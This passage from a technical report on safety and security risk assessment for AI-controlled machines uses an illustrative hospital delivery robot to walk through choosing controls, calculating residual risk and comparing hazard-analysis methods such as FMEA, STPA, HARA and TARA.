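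| Group | Risks | Those among the 14 top risks |
|---|---|---|
| Processing and decision-making | 9 | Deceiving the driving system with adversarial techniques; a hostile country altering it during training; reaching it through other vehicle systems |
| Vehicle control | 14 | Disrupting the moving vehicle by radio; making the battery burn; manipulating electronic control units |
| Communication and connectivity | 25 | Using these systems to reach others |
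| Sensing | 12 | Using sensors to reach other systems; using other systems to reach sensors |
| Charging infrastructure | 8 | Overcharging the battery until it overheats or explodes |
| Cloud and back-end systems | 19 | Putting a backdoor in a widely used open-source library; sending a malicious update over the air |
| High-risk suppliers | 18 | A hostile country forcing a vehicle maker to tamper with its fleet; the same with a major parts supplier |

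The top 14 risks are all those rated "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination any risk in the assessment received. The NIS Cooperation Group lists them in no particular order.

That is less helpful to a company than to a government. All three attacks on the hospital robot have close counterparts among the 14: the malicious update, the adversarial techniques and the attack by radio. A robot maker that used the same categories would learn that all three deserve attention, but not where to start. It also couldn't copy the method exactly, because the document describing it is internal to the group.

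The ratings for onboard AI are based more on judgement than on experience. The assessment found no recorded attack that directly targeted a vehicle's AI, although researchers have demonstrated such attacks. In one demonstration, phantom road signs inserted into a digital billboard advertisement made a car's autopilot stop in the middle of the road. The experts considered real attacks plausible but hard to prove because the systems are so complex. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried, but it means that the "medium" rating is not based on an observed frequency.

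Some of the ratings also depend on how the experts separated likelihood from impact and one asset from another. They gave suppliers collecting sensitive data a lower impact rating because it is already happening, but that is a reason to raise the likelihood rating instead. Sensors scored fairly low partly because the group attributed the harm from false lidar readings to the software that misinterprets them. A company that divided its assets differently could give the same attack a different score.

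The assessment is strongest on suppliers. It describes how a tractor maker remotely disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine in 2022, and how a bus operator found in 2025 that the manufacturer could stop its buses through an undisclosed function. The group thinks fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation normally keeps manufacturers from abusing such access, but that a government could force them to abuse it. Existing vehicle rules do little to prevent this, since manufacturers check the content of their own updates. For the hospital robot, a signature check would stop an intruder's model but accept one the maker had signed under pressure.

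The assessment ends with 16 non-binding recommendations. Eight are for the Commission and include measures to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for decision-making, communication and control systems that can be updated remotely. Four are for member states, which should have the power to exclude such suppliers from critical supply chains. Vehicle makers should take the identified risks into account, harden their cloud systems and tell customers more about the data their cars produce. Operators of charging stations should quickly adopt the security measures that EU law already requires. A study of 235 fast-charging systems in four European countries found that only 12% encrypted their connections with TLS, the standard protocol.

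The group also asks member states to consider sharing information about incidents involving these vehicles. If they share it, the next assessment could base at least some of its likelihood ratings on actual incidents.

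## Choosing controls from the table

The radio takeover has the highest score, but the hospital robot's maker still has to decide how to handle it. The maker can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with controls, transfer part of it to someone else, or accept it.

Avoiding a risk is the most thorough option, but it is easy to overlook because people tend to treat anything already in the table as necessary. If the maker removed the maintenance radio and technicians used a cable, the risk in that row would fall from 7.5 injury days a year to zero.

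*A pragmatic mission-centric approach to ICT risk and security* (Mancini, 2023) gives a less drastic example from the Norwegian armed forces. An uncrewed vessel that identifies sea mines has to carry classified data on what they look like, and an enemy could steal that data during a long mission. The armed forces could let the vessel navigate and collect sonar readings, but analyse the readings on land. The work would take longer and cost more, which Mancini considers acceptable for a routine task.

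Transferring a risk usually means using insurance or a contract. An insurer may pay for a patient's broken hip, but the patient is still injured. Transfer therefore improves the financial rating but does not change the safety rating.

In SAFE-AI, MITRE's framework for selecting controls, Kressel and colleagues list ignoring a risk alongside accepting and transferring it. An accepted risk, unlike an ignored one, has a record of who accepted it, why and until when. Setting the acceptable level of risk before estimating the actual risk, as in Mancini's example, makes it harder to move the limit to fit the result. The hospital should have a say in the limit for injuries, because its patients would be the ones hurt.

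Suppose the hospital will accept at most 1 injury day a year from any row. All three attacks exceed that. The hospital also wants to keep the radio, because technicians could use it to move a robot that has stopped in a doorway. The maker therefore has to reduce the risks.

### From a row to a requirement

The team first turns the threat in each row into a goal that states what should be true instead, such as "The robot runs only models that the maker has released." An engineer can't test the goal directly, so the team then writes a requirement that the robot could visibly fail. The control is whatever meets the requirement, and it needs an owner and some evidence that it works. The table is illustrative.

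| Row | Goal | Requirement | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered model update | The robot runs only models that the maker has released | The robot refuses any model without the maker's valid signature and keeps running its current version | Signed updates | Hardware team | Log of a test with unsigned, altered and wrongly signed files |
| Radio takeover | Only technicians can drive the robot by radio | The robot ignores driving commands from any device that a technician hasn't paired with it at the locked service panel | Authenticated pairing | Hardware team | Report from outside testers who tried to drive it from the corridor |
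| All three | Collisions are rarer and less harmful | The robot never exceeds 0.7 m/s, whatever command it receives | Speed limit in the motor controller | Control team | Speeds measured while the software requests 1.5 m/s |

The first requirement covers what happens after the robot rejects a model, because a robot that rejected a bad model and then stopped working would create a new problem. The fleet administrators don't own the signature check, because the threat is an intruder with their level of access.

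Sheh and colleagues recommend going through a whole catalogue of controls and making one person responsible for each. A named person is better than a team, as long as someone updates the name when that person leaves.

Kressel and colleagues provide questions assessors can ask a system's owners to gather evidence about its controls, along with the answers to expect. Interviews are a good way to find out whether anyone has thought about a control, but they are weak evidence that the robot would refuse a bad file. A tester can check that in an hour.

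### Which factor a control changes

Each control should lower at least one of the three factors in the risk formula. If the team can't say which, the control probably doesn't belong in that row.

| Factor | Kind of control | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| T (attempts a year) | Access limits | Only two administrators can publish a model |
| T | Deterrence | Visible cameras in the server room |
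| V (chance of success) | Signed models | The robot refuses a swapped detector |
| V | Data checks | A second person reviews a sample of the contractor's labels |
| V | Input monitoring | Software flags camera images unlike those in training |
| C (injury days per success) | Speed limits | The robot can't exceed 0.7 m/s |
| C | Independent sensors | The lidar can trigger the brakes without the detector |
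| C | Safe stops | The robot brakes smoothly and leaves room for a bed |

Deterrence is the hardest of these to quantify, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. It also can't prevent unintentional attacks, such as when a visitor's patterned shirt confuses the detector.

An independent sensor can lower either V or C, depending on what the team counts as a successful attack. For the tampered update, the attack succeeds once the altered detector is running, so a lidar that stops the robot in time lowers C. For the pattern, the team planned to measure V by how often the robot hits a dummy, so the same lidar lowers V. Either choice is fine, but counting the lidar under both in the same row would make the risk look smaller than it is.

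### The preference order of machinery safety

The international standard ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) gives machine builders an order for choosing controls, with inherently safe design first, then guards and other protective measures, then information for users. ISO's draft revision keeps these three steps. An older edition (ISO, 2003) puts design first because safety built into the machine is likely to last, whereas guards may fail or people may bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

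The order works well for accidents. To protect wheelchair users whom the detector misses, for example, slowing the robot is better than adding a sensor, and adding a sensor is better than putting up a sign asking people to keep clear.

It works less well against attacks. Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo, in a 2018 report for the Finnish research centre VTT, warn that a security problem can make a safety function malfunction or bypass inherently safe design. For example, if the robot's speed limit is a setting in the route and motor software, an intruder on the fleet server could change it. If the limit is in the motor controller, and the controller accepts no changes over the network, the intruder would have to open the robot. If the gears can't turn the wheels any faster, the intruder would have to rebuild the robot.

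Guards also fail differently under attack. A sensor that misses one obstacle in a thousand is a good guard against accidents, but an attacker who knows how to cause that miss can cause it every time. Instructions don't restrain someone who wants to do harm, but they can help the defenders, for example by showing nurses where the stop button is.

Also, unlike a safe gear ratio, which stays safe, a login system that was secure last year may not be secure now. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security. So a maker can't design out every attack once and for all, and the updates it sends also need protection.

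The preference order is therefore most useful for consequences. The kinetic energy of a 100 kg robot depends on its speed, no matter who or what set it moving. For vulnerabilities, the first step still applies when the maker can remove a radio or an unused function. After that, the team should ask who could switch each control off.

### Calculating the residual risk

Authenticated pairing lowers V for the radio takeover from 0.5 to 0.1, because an attacker would have to steal a paired device or find a flaw in the pairing. Signed updates lower V for the tampered update from 0.3 to 0.05. We assume the speed limit halves C in every row. All these figures are illustrative. The table shows the risk in injury days a year as the maker adds each control.

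| Controls in place | Tampered model update | Visual pattern | Radio takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Authenticated pairing | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Pairing and signed updates | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Pairing, signed updates and speed limit | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

On its own, the speed limit would cut the total from 12.5 injury days to 6.25, a larger reduction than either pairing or signing would achieve alone. When it is added last, it removes only 2.0, compared with 2.5 for signing. The team should compare whole combinations of controls, because the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added.

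The table also doesn't account for attackers who switch targets. If the maker adds only the pairing and half of the radio's attackers move to the fleet server, as in the earlier example, the total is 9.5 instead of 6.5, and half of the expected benefit is lost. If the maker adds all three controls, the same shift barely changes the total, because the fleet server is no longer an easier target. This is a good reason to fix the radio and the updates together.

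The pattern now accounts for half of the remaining risk, and neither pairing nor signing affects it. Its score of 1.0 is exactly at the hospital's limit, but V for the pattern could be from 0.01 to 0.4. With the speed limit in place, the row's score could therefore be between 0.2 and 8, and the total between 1.2 and 9. The hospital shouldn't accept this row until the team has done the test with the dummy.

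### Why the speed limit helps so much

At 0.7 m/s, the robot needs about 0.6 metres to stop, down from almost 1.9. It travels 0.35 metres while reacting and 0.245 while braking. In the earlier example, the robot began reacting 1.2 metres from a patient and hit them. At this lower speed, it would stop about 0.6 metres short of them. Even on a wet floor that halved its braking rate, it would stop in 0.84 metres.

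If the patient is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, they still collide, but the robot has slowed to about 0.5 m/s instead of travelling at 1.5 m/s. If nothing makes the robot brake, it hits the patient with about 25 joules of energy instead of 112.

The speed limit doesn't depend on what went wrong, so it would help if the detector missed a wheelchair, a new attack fooled it or a programmer made a mistake, even in cases that nobody thought to put in the table. A signature check only helps against models that the maker didn't sign. But the speed limit can't stop camera footage from leaking, and 25 joules is still about 15 times the chest threshold for robot arms that work beside people.

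Halving C is a rough assumption. It fits the crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard, in which the chance of a broken shinbone roughly halved when the speed dropped from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s. But a fall can cause a serious head injury at any collision speed, and four-fifths of C for the tampered update comes from a rare death. If the limit made bruises milder without making deaths rarer, C in that row would fall only from 50 to 45. The main reason for halving it is that the robot would now avoid some collisions.

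Slowing the robot reduces the number of deliveries it can make. Suppose a round trip is 420 metres, with another five minutes for loading and waiting. The trip takes just under 10 minutes at 1.5 m/s and 15 minutes at 0.7 m/s, so one robot's deliveries in a 12-hour day fall from 74 to 48, or by about 35%. The hospital would need roughly three robots to do the work of two, or it would have to accept later samples, which can also harm patients.

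An obvious compromise is to allow 1.5 m/s in a service corridor that patients don't use. The limit would then depend on the robot's estimate of its position, which false lidar readings can make wrong. The maker would also have to put the limit in software that can change it. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how much of the route is in the service corridor, but a single fixed limit is much easier to test.

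### Using catalogues of controls

Teams can take their controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US government agencies use. Kressel and colleagues picked out 100 of these controls that matter for AI. They divide a system into its environment (such as networks and computers), its AI platform (the software), its models and its data. For each threat, their table lists the controls that apply to each part and describes the risk that would remain.

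The description of the remaining risk is the most useful part, because a team can challenge it. For attacks through a model's input, the remaining risk is that "carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent", and for missing updates, it is that an update could itself be compromised.

This catalogue would give the hospital robot's team mixed results. It lists device authentication, which would lead the team to the pairing. It also lists signed components, but the table assigns them to the environment and the platform, not to models. A team that followed the table literally might sign the robot's software but not the detector's weights, although a separate integrity control does cover models.

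The table is less useful for the pattern on a shirt. Kressel and colleagues mention physical patches that deceive a model, but the only control they list for physical breaches is tamper resistance and detection, which doesn't apply because someone wearing the shirt never tampers with the robot. They also cover crafted input, but their example is a form sent to the US tax authority.

None of the 100 controls limits speed or movement. The closest is "fail in a known state", which is little help if that state leaves a robot in a doorway with its wheels locked. The catalogue is useful for finding ways to lower T and V, but a team that relied on it alone would miss limits on speed or movement, the one control that works on every row of the example.

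NIST is developing its own selections of controls for AI, called overlays, which adapt controls from the catalogue to particular uses. An annotated outline from NIST (2026) adapts least privilege, the rule that nobody should have more access than they need, to cover services, models and data pipelines as well as people. For the hospital robot, that would mean asking why fleet administrators can change the detector, the planner and the motor software with the same account.

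The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. According to Kressel and colleagues' table, that set omits both signed components and failing in a known state. The outline's provisional list adds fail-safe procedures. But the outline's two examples are predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants, so it offers little guidance on machines that can collide with people.

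NIST planned to release the first full drafts by mid-2026. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated in October and lists only a concept paper and the outline. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft list of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them. This list may be more relevant to the robot's language-model planner.

Software can do some of the matching. *SESAME* (Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks up known flaws in a robot's software, links them to known attack patterns and retrieves the recommended mitigation for each pattern. It then generates scripts that watch for signs of these attacks while the robot is running. One of the method's two trials used a fleet of hospital robots, but the real-world part of that trial took place in the manufacturer's kitchen area.

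A demonstration on ROS, a widely used set of robot software, found 11 known flaws. For one of the underlying weaknesses, the catalogue returned no attack patterns and therefore no mitigations. The method also starts from published software flaws, so it would find nothing for the patterned shirt or the missing wheelchair pictures.

### Applying general frameworks to uncrewed aircraft

Sheh and colleagues, two of whom work at NIST, looked at how far general guidance can help with uncrewed systems. They used two NIST frameworks. The Cybersecurity Framework groups security work into governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering, and the AI Risk Management Framework covers governing, mapping, measuring and managing. They took the controls from SP 800-53 because neither framework is a checklist.

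The main example is a police or fire service that keeps drones in weatherproof pods on rooftops. When an emergency call comes in, a drone takes off by itself, and it may be connected to the dispatch system and digital maps. The analysis first covers every system that the drone communicates with, then the drone's own receivers and onboard computers. An attacker may want the drone only as a poorly protected way into the dispatch network.

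Ordinary IT policies can make this worse. Many organisations require their IT department to manage every device centrally, which is often impossible for a drone's onboard computers. A hospital with a delivery robot could easily face the same problem. Sheh and colleagues warn that an organisation in this position may ignore the new risks. They suggest changing the policy to deliberately allow the drones onto the network, and adding other protections.

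They also explain why taking away a dangerous driver's licence is a control that doesn't carry over to fleets. Everyone else can still drive, but every drone in a fleet may have the same AI "driver", so the equivalent is to ground them all, which they don't consider viable. That judgement seems too strong for a hospital, where porters could carry samples for a day, but it may be true of an emergency service. In either case, being able to go back to an earlier model is much better than having to ground the whole fleet.

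Participants at a February 2024 workshop, mostly from public safety organisations, voted on the questions that buyers should ask. The top ten include whether a system can detect a situation unlike its training and whether there is a plan for returning to a good model. These questions are useful for drafting requirements. The paper doesn't score any risks or test any controls, so it is better evidence of where general guidance falls short than of which controls work. The National Law Review reported that NIST has since started to combine security and AI guidance in a preliminary draft called the Cyber AI Profile.

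### When controls conflict

Sheh and colleagues caution that a badly applied control can do more damage than no control. Mancini gives the example of authenticating sensor data in self-driving vehicles. This makes it harder to feed the vehicle false readings, but the extra processing could delay the control system and create a safety hazard.

If authentication added 0.1 seconds to the hospital robot's reaction time, its stopping distance would grow by 15 cm at 1.5 m/s and by 7 cm at 0.7 m/s. At the lower speed, the robot could take an extra 0.86 seconds to react and still stop before reaching a patient standing 1.2 metres away, so the speed limit leaves time for authentication. Signed updates don't slow the robot's reactions, because it checks a model when it installs it and not each time it scans the corridor.

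Pairing creates a different conflict. If only a paired device can control the robot, a nurse without one can't stop it. The simplest solution is to require authentication for commands that move the robot, but not for the stop button on its body. Strangers could then stop the robot, which is a nuisance and occasionally dangerous, but usually less dangerous than staff being unable to stop it.

Some controls also give attackers something new to exploit. If input monitoring stops the robot whenever an image looks strange, anyone could stop the robot by showing it such an image. Keeping old models for emergencies is sensible, but an intruder could reinstall one with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The requirement should therefore specify which versions the robot may go back to and who can approve the change.

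Signed updates also create a new target, the maker's signing key. The key should become asset 13 in the inventory, with its own row in the table. Otherwise the maker may discover only after a theft that it has no way to replace the key on robots already in hospitals.

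## Comparison with established hazard-analysis methods

The hospital robot's maker could use several safety-engineering methods that long predate language models in machines, either instead of a TCV table or alongside it. The methods start from different points, so the choice of method affects which causes a team is likely to notice.

Take one accident. The robot, as first designed, drives at 1.5 m/s towards a patient in a wheelchair. The person detector doesn't report the patient, and the robot hits them. Four things could have contributed, all of them illustrative:

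- Dirty lens: disinfectant spray has left a film on the camera.
- Wheelchair gap: the detector's training pictures show few people in wheelchairs.
- Late braking: the lidar sees the patient, but the route software ignores obstacles more than 1.2 metres away, and the robot needs 1.875 metres to stop.
- Swapped detector: an intruder has put an altered model on the fleet server.

### FMEA and fault trees

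Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes it in five steps. The team divides the system into components, records each one's function, and lists how each could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure and chooses measures against the worst. The score, called the risk priority number, multiplies ratings from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detection, so it has the same faults as any other product of ratings.

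One failure of the robot's camera is a blurred image caused by the dirty lens. If the team rates it 5 for severity, 3 for probability and 4 for detection, multiplying the ratings gives a score of 60 out of a possible 125. The detection rating normally rises as a failure gets harder to spot. Sulaman and colleagues reverse this scale, so a team that copied it would give higher priority to the failures it was most likely to catch.

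FMEA would also produce a row for the detector missing a person, but it would probably give a vague cause such as "model error", because a detector that misses people in wheelchairs hasn't broken. Because FMEA takes one failure at a time, an analyst could easily write "the lidar stops the robot" next to that row without checking from what distance.

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). Analysts start with the accident at the top of a diagram and work down through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates, until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. They then identify the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the accident.

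In the robot's tree, a collision requires the detector to miss the patient and the lidar to fail as a backup. If the detector misses one patient in 100 and the lidar breaks down one time in 50, multiplying the two gives one collision for every 5,000 patients in the robot's path. But at full speed the lidar triggers the brakes too late even when it works, so the true figure is one in 100. The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, although the detector and the software that reads the lidar run on the same computer. An analyst could add both problems to the tree, but would have to think of them first.

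### HAZOP guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team starts from the design and works out how each part could deviate from what the designers intended. Sulaman and colleagues describe a typical team as five or six people from different disciplines, plus a leader. The method comes from the chemical industry, where it was applied to flows of liquids and gases. For a robot, the team would apply guide words such as "no", "part of", "late" and "other than" to each flow of data, then record the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation that makes sense.

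Applying the guide word "no" to the list of people that the detector sends to the route software would lead analysts to the dirty lens. With "part of", they might consider a list that includes a nurse but leaves out the patient whose wheelchair she is pushing, and someone would probably then ask why. Applying "late" to the brake command could lead them to the late braking if any of them knows the stopping distance.

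### HARA

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in the electronics of road vehicles. The team defines the system, imagines each function going wrong, and combines each malfunction with a driving situation. It rates the resulting event on three scales:

- Severity: from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- Exposure: how often the situation arises, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (very often).
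- Controllability: whether the people involved could avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (hardly ever).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. If no rating is 0, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the safeguard. The analysis produces a list of safety goals, each with a level.

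ISO 26262 doesn't apply to delivery robots, but a team can easily use its scales for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The result depends heavily on which person the team assumes is in the corridor. A patient who can't move aside and could break a hip might be rated S2, E4 and C3, which gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) C. A healthy visitor who can step out of the way might be rated S1, E4 and C1, which gives only QM (quality management), the category below the ASIL levels.

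Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for delivery vans that drive themselves around a depot. They applied four guide words to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. They identified eight hazardous events, from brake failure to losing contact with the depot's computers, all of which end with a van hitting a pedestrian. Their six safety goals need only QM or ASIL A at low speed with restricted access, but the goal of limiting speed rises to ASIL C when vans travel at up to 25 mph and people walk freely.

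The hospital robot is slow, but it works in corridors open to everyone. Pandey and colleagues publish no ratings for that combination of low speed and open access, so the robot's maker couldn't use their ratings.

The depot design also contains a mistake that a HARA is poorly suited to finding, because no part would have malfunctioned and the van would be following its specification. The van stops if it has received nothing from the depot for three seconds. The design assumes that at 15 mph the van travels 10 metres in that time, which matches the range of its sensors, but it would actually travel about 20 metres.

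For the case where the robot misses a patient, a HARA would give the maker a safety goal, such as "the robot stops before it hits anyone in its path", and an integrity level for that goal. It wouldn't identify the dirty lens or the other causes, which engineers usually look for afterwards with FMEA or fault trees.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

The wheelchair gap isn't a malfunction either. The detector works as trained, but not well enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

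The team describes what the function should do and its known weaknesses. It then looks for triggering conditions, circumstances in which a weakness leads to harm, and for ways people might foreseeably misuse the system. Next it improves the function or narrows the operating domain, and tests the robot in known dangerous scenarios. Finally it searches for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, usually by driving for long periods in realistic conditions. The output is a set of scenarios with evidence of how the system performs in them.

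For the hospital robot, the triggering condition is a person in a wheelchair. If the detector misses a dummy in a wheelchair in 12 of 60 test runs and a standing dummy in 1 of 60, the maker could add training pictures, or keep the robot off wards where many patients use wheelchairs until the next version is ready. Of the methods compared here, this one leads most directly to measuring the problem.

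ISO 21448 doesn't cover attacks, so a printed pattern that hides a person from a detector belongs in a security analysis. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) also point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. A team therefore has to work out for itself what counts as a known weakness of a model.

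### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats an accident as a failure to control the system. A broken part is only one possible cause. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. It then diagrams the control structure, showing which people or components command which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe.

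This illustrative table does so for the route software's command to brake.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software never brakes for a patient whom the detector missed |
| Given when it causes harm | The robot brakes hard while someone is walking close behind it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts 1.2 metres from a patient, at 1.5 m/s |
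| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release when the patient drops out of the camera's view, although they are still in front of the wheels |

The third row covers the late braking. The lidar measured the distance correctly, the software followed its setting and the brakes worked. The team next asks how the command could come too late, which means asking why someone chose 1.2 metres. Perhaps the people who wrote the route software assumed that the detector would deal with patients, while the people who trained the detector accepted some misses because they thought the lidar would catch them.

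The output is a list of constraints. Here, the robot must stop within 1.2 metres. With the same reaction time and braking rate as before, that means 0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 1.2, so the robot must stay below about 1.13 m/s or start reacting to obstacles further away.

STPA can also find the other causes, since a dirty lens and a gap in the training pictures can both cause wrong feedback. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) says STPA finds more causes than traditional methods, including many that involve no failure. But a diagram of the robot in the corridor doesn't include the labelling contractor, so the team would have to extend the control structure to cover how the maker trains and releases its models.

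A security variant, often called STPA-Sec, uses the same diagram and unsafe commands, but the team then works out how someone could cause each command on purpose. That would lead the team to the swapped detector and to an intruder who changes the 1.2-metre setting to 0.2. STPA-Sec is good at showing what an attacker would need to achieve, but the team still needs a catalogue of attacks or a TARA to find out how they could do it.

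### TARA

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the method in ISO/SAE 21434. The hospital robot's team has already used its impact and feasibility ratings. Marques and colleagues describe a process in which analysts define the system, list its assets and decide which security property each one needs. The analysts describe the harm to a road user if that property is lost, and then the threat that could cause the loss. Next they trace attack paths, rate impact and feasibility, and decide how to treat each risk.

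A TARA is the method most similar to a TCV table. It mainly adds the attack path, a sequence of deliberate actions that would carry out the threat. Analysts can work out the path backwards from the threat or forwards from a known flaw. Marques and colleagues build their paths from a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. In their headlamp example, the attacker gets in over Bluetooth and passes through a chain of control units to reach the lamp.

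An attacker could swap the detector by stealing an administrator's password, logging in to the fleet server, uploading the altered model and waiting for the robots to install it, or by bribing an administrator. A single row in a TCV table can cover both attack paths, but two-step login would block only the first, so tracing the paths is worth the effort for the most serious rows. A TARA would miss the dirty lens, the wheelchair gap and the late braking because none of them involves an attacker.

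### How the methods compare with a TCV table

The last column below is a judgement about the four example causes. A skilled analyst could find any of them with almost any of these methods.

| Method | Starts from | Output | Causes it would probably find |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each component | Ranked list of failures | Dirty lens |
| Fault tree | One accident | Combinations of events that cause it | Dirty lens |
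| HAZOP | Each flow in the design | Deviations with causes and safeguards | Dirty lens, perhaps the wheelchair gap |
| HARA | Each function | Safety goals with integrity levels | None, but it sets the goal of not hitting the patient |
| ISO 21448 | The intended function and its weaknesses | Scenarios with test evidence | Wheelchair gap, dirty lens |
| STPA | Losses and the control structure | Unsafe commands and constraints | Late braking, and the swapped detector with STPA-Sec |
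| TARA | Assets and their security properties | Attack paths, risk values and treatments | Swapped detector |
| TCV table | Inventory of AI assets | Rows that link each asset to a control | Swapped detector, wheelchair gap |

A TCV table is good for finding tampering and supplier problems because its inventory includes things that aren't on the robot, such as the labelling contractor and the fleet server. An FMEA based on a list of the robot's components would not cover these. The table can also reveal the wheelchair gap, since the training pictures have their own entry.

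An asset inventory is weak at identifying hazards like late braking, which isn't a property of any one asset. The entries for the lidar and the route software could both be complete and correct without revealing the problem. The hospital robot's team found it only when calculating the stopping distance for a different row of the table. With STPA, the team would have found it directly, because analysts routinely check whether a control action could come too late.

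### What head-to-head studies have found

Few studies have compared these methods on the same system, and even fewer have done so in controlled experiments. None of the main comparisons includes a TCV table, so the argument for combining one with other methods is based more on reasoning than on measured results.

The most detailed comparison is by Sulaman and colleagues. They applied FMEA to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes, and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards.

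The paper reports that STPA and FMEA had 13 hazards in common and that STPA alone found another nine. Its list of matches shows 11 in common and 11 found only by STPA. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. By either count, there were eight hazards that only FMEA found. A team that had used only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards that the two methods found together.

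The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. FMEA covered 19 of the 30 hazards, STPA covered 22, and 11 were in both sets. If the methods were independent and every hazard equally easy to find, the total would be 19 × 22 / 11, or 38, leaving eight that both missed. The real total is probably higher, because hazards that are hard to find with one method tend to be hard to find with another.

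About 73% of the hazards found only by STPA involved software, compared with 62% of those found only by FMEA, a small difference given that STPA is often recommended for software. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver interacts little with the system.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three groups of seven each analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system, to write safety requirements for the software.

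| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

These results favour STPA less strongly than they appear to. The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers combined the three lists without removing duplicates. If so, the column shows how much each group wrote down, not how complete its list was. Per minute, STPA produced only about 10% more than FMEA. The groups had two hours for each task, so some of those using STPA may have run out of time. Each group produced one joint list per task, so the comparison rests on nine lists.

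The figures for types of requirement are better evidence, because duplicates don't raise them. Fault trees did badly on that measure, and the gap between STPA and FMEA was modest. A fault tree covers one accident at a time, so its narrower list is unsurprising.

Other comparisons provide weaker evidence. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aircraft industry's standard process on a wheel brake and reported that STPA found hazards the process had missed, but Leveson invented STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also concludes that STPA is preferable to functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function could fail. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency braking but judged them using a model of whether people would accept and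 use them. This helps a manager choose a method but doesn't show which one finds the most hazards.

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extended STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running, and applied it to three examples from earlier papers. The examples show that engineers can use STPA on such systems, but do not show that it works better than the alternatives.

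Large organisations often use several methods at once. A study of electronic throttle control, listed in *Research & Evaluation*, a catalogue from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, combined HAZOP, FMEA and STPA and produced five safety goals and 204 requirements. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) also produced five safety goals, but 73 requirements. These totals mostly depend on how complex the system is and how finely the analysts divide their requirements, so they are a poor way to compare methods.

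The self-driving car company Waymo was using fault trees, FMEA and STPA, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It thought STPA might be better at spotting dangerous interactions. It developed its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves.

### Workflows that combine methods

Attempts to combine safety and security analysis go back at least to 2015, when the SAHARA method joined HARA with STRIDE. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, 2020) describes another combination, tried in the TIGARS project. The test vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart that used machine learning to detect obstacles and was meant to serve as a taxi on private land.

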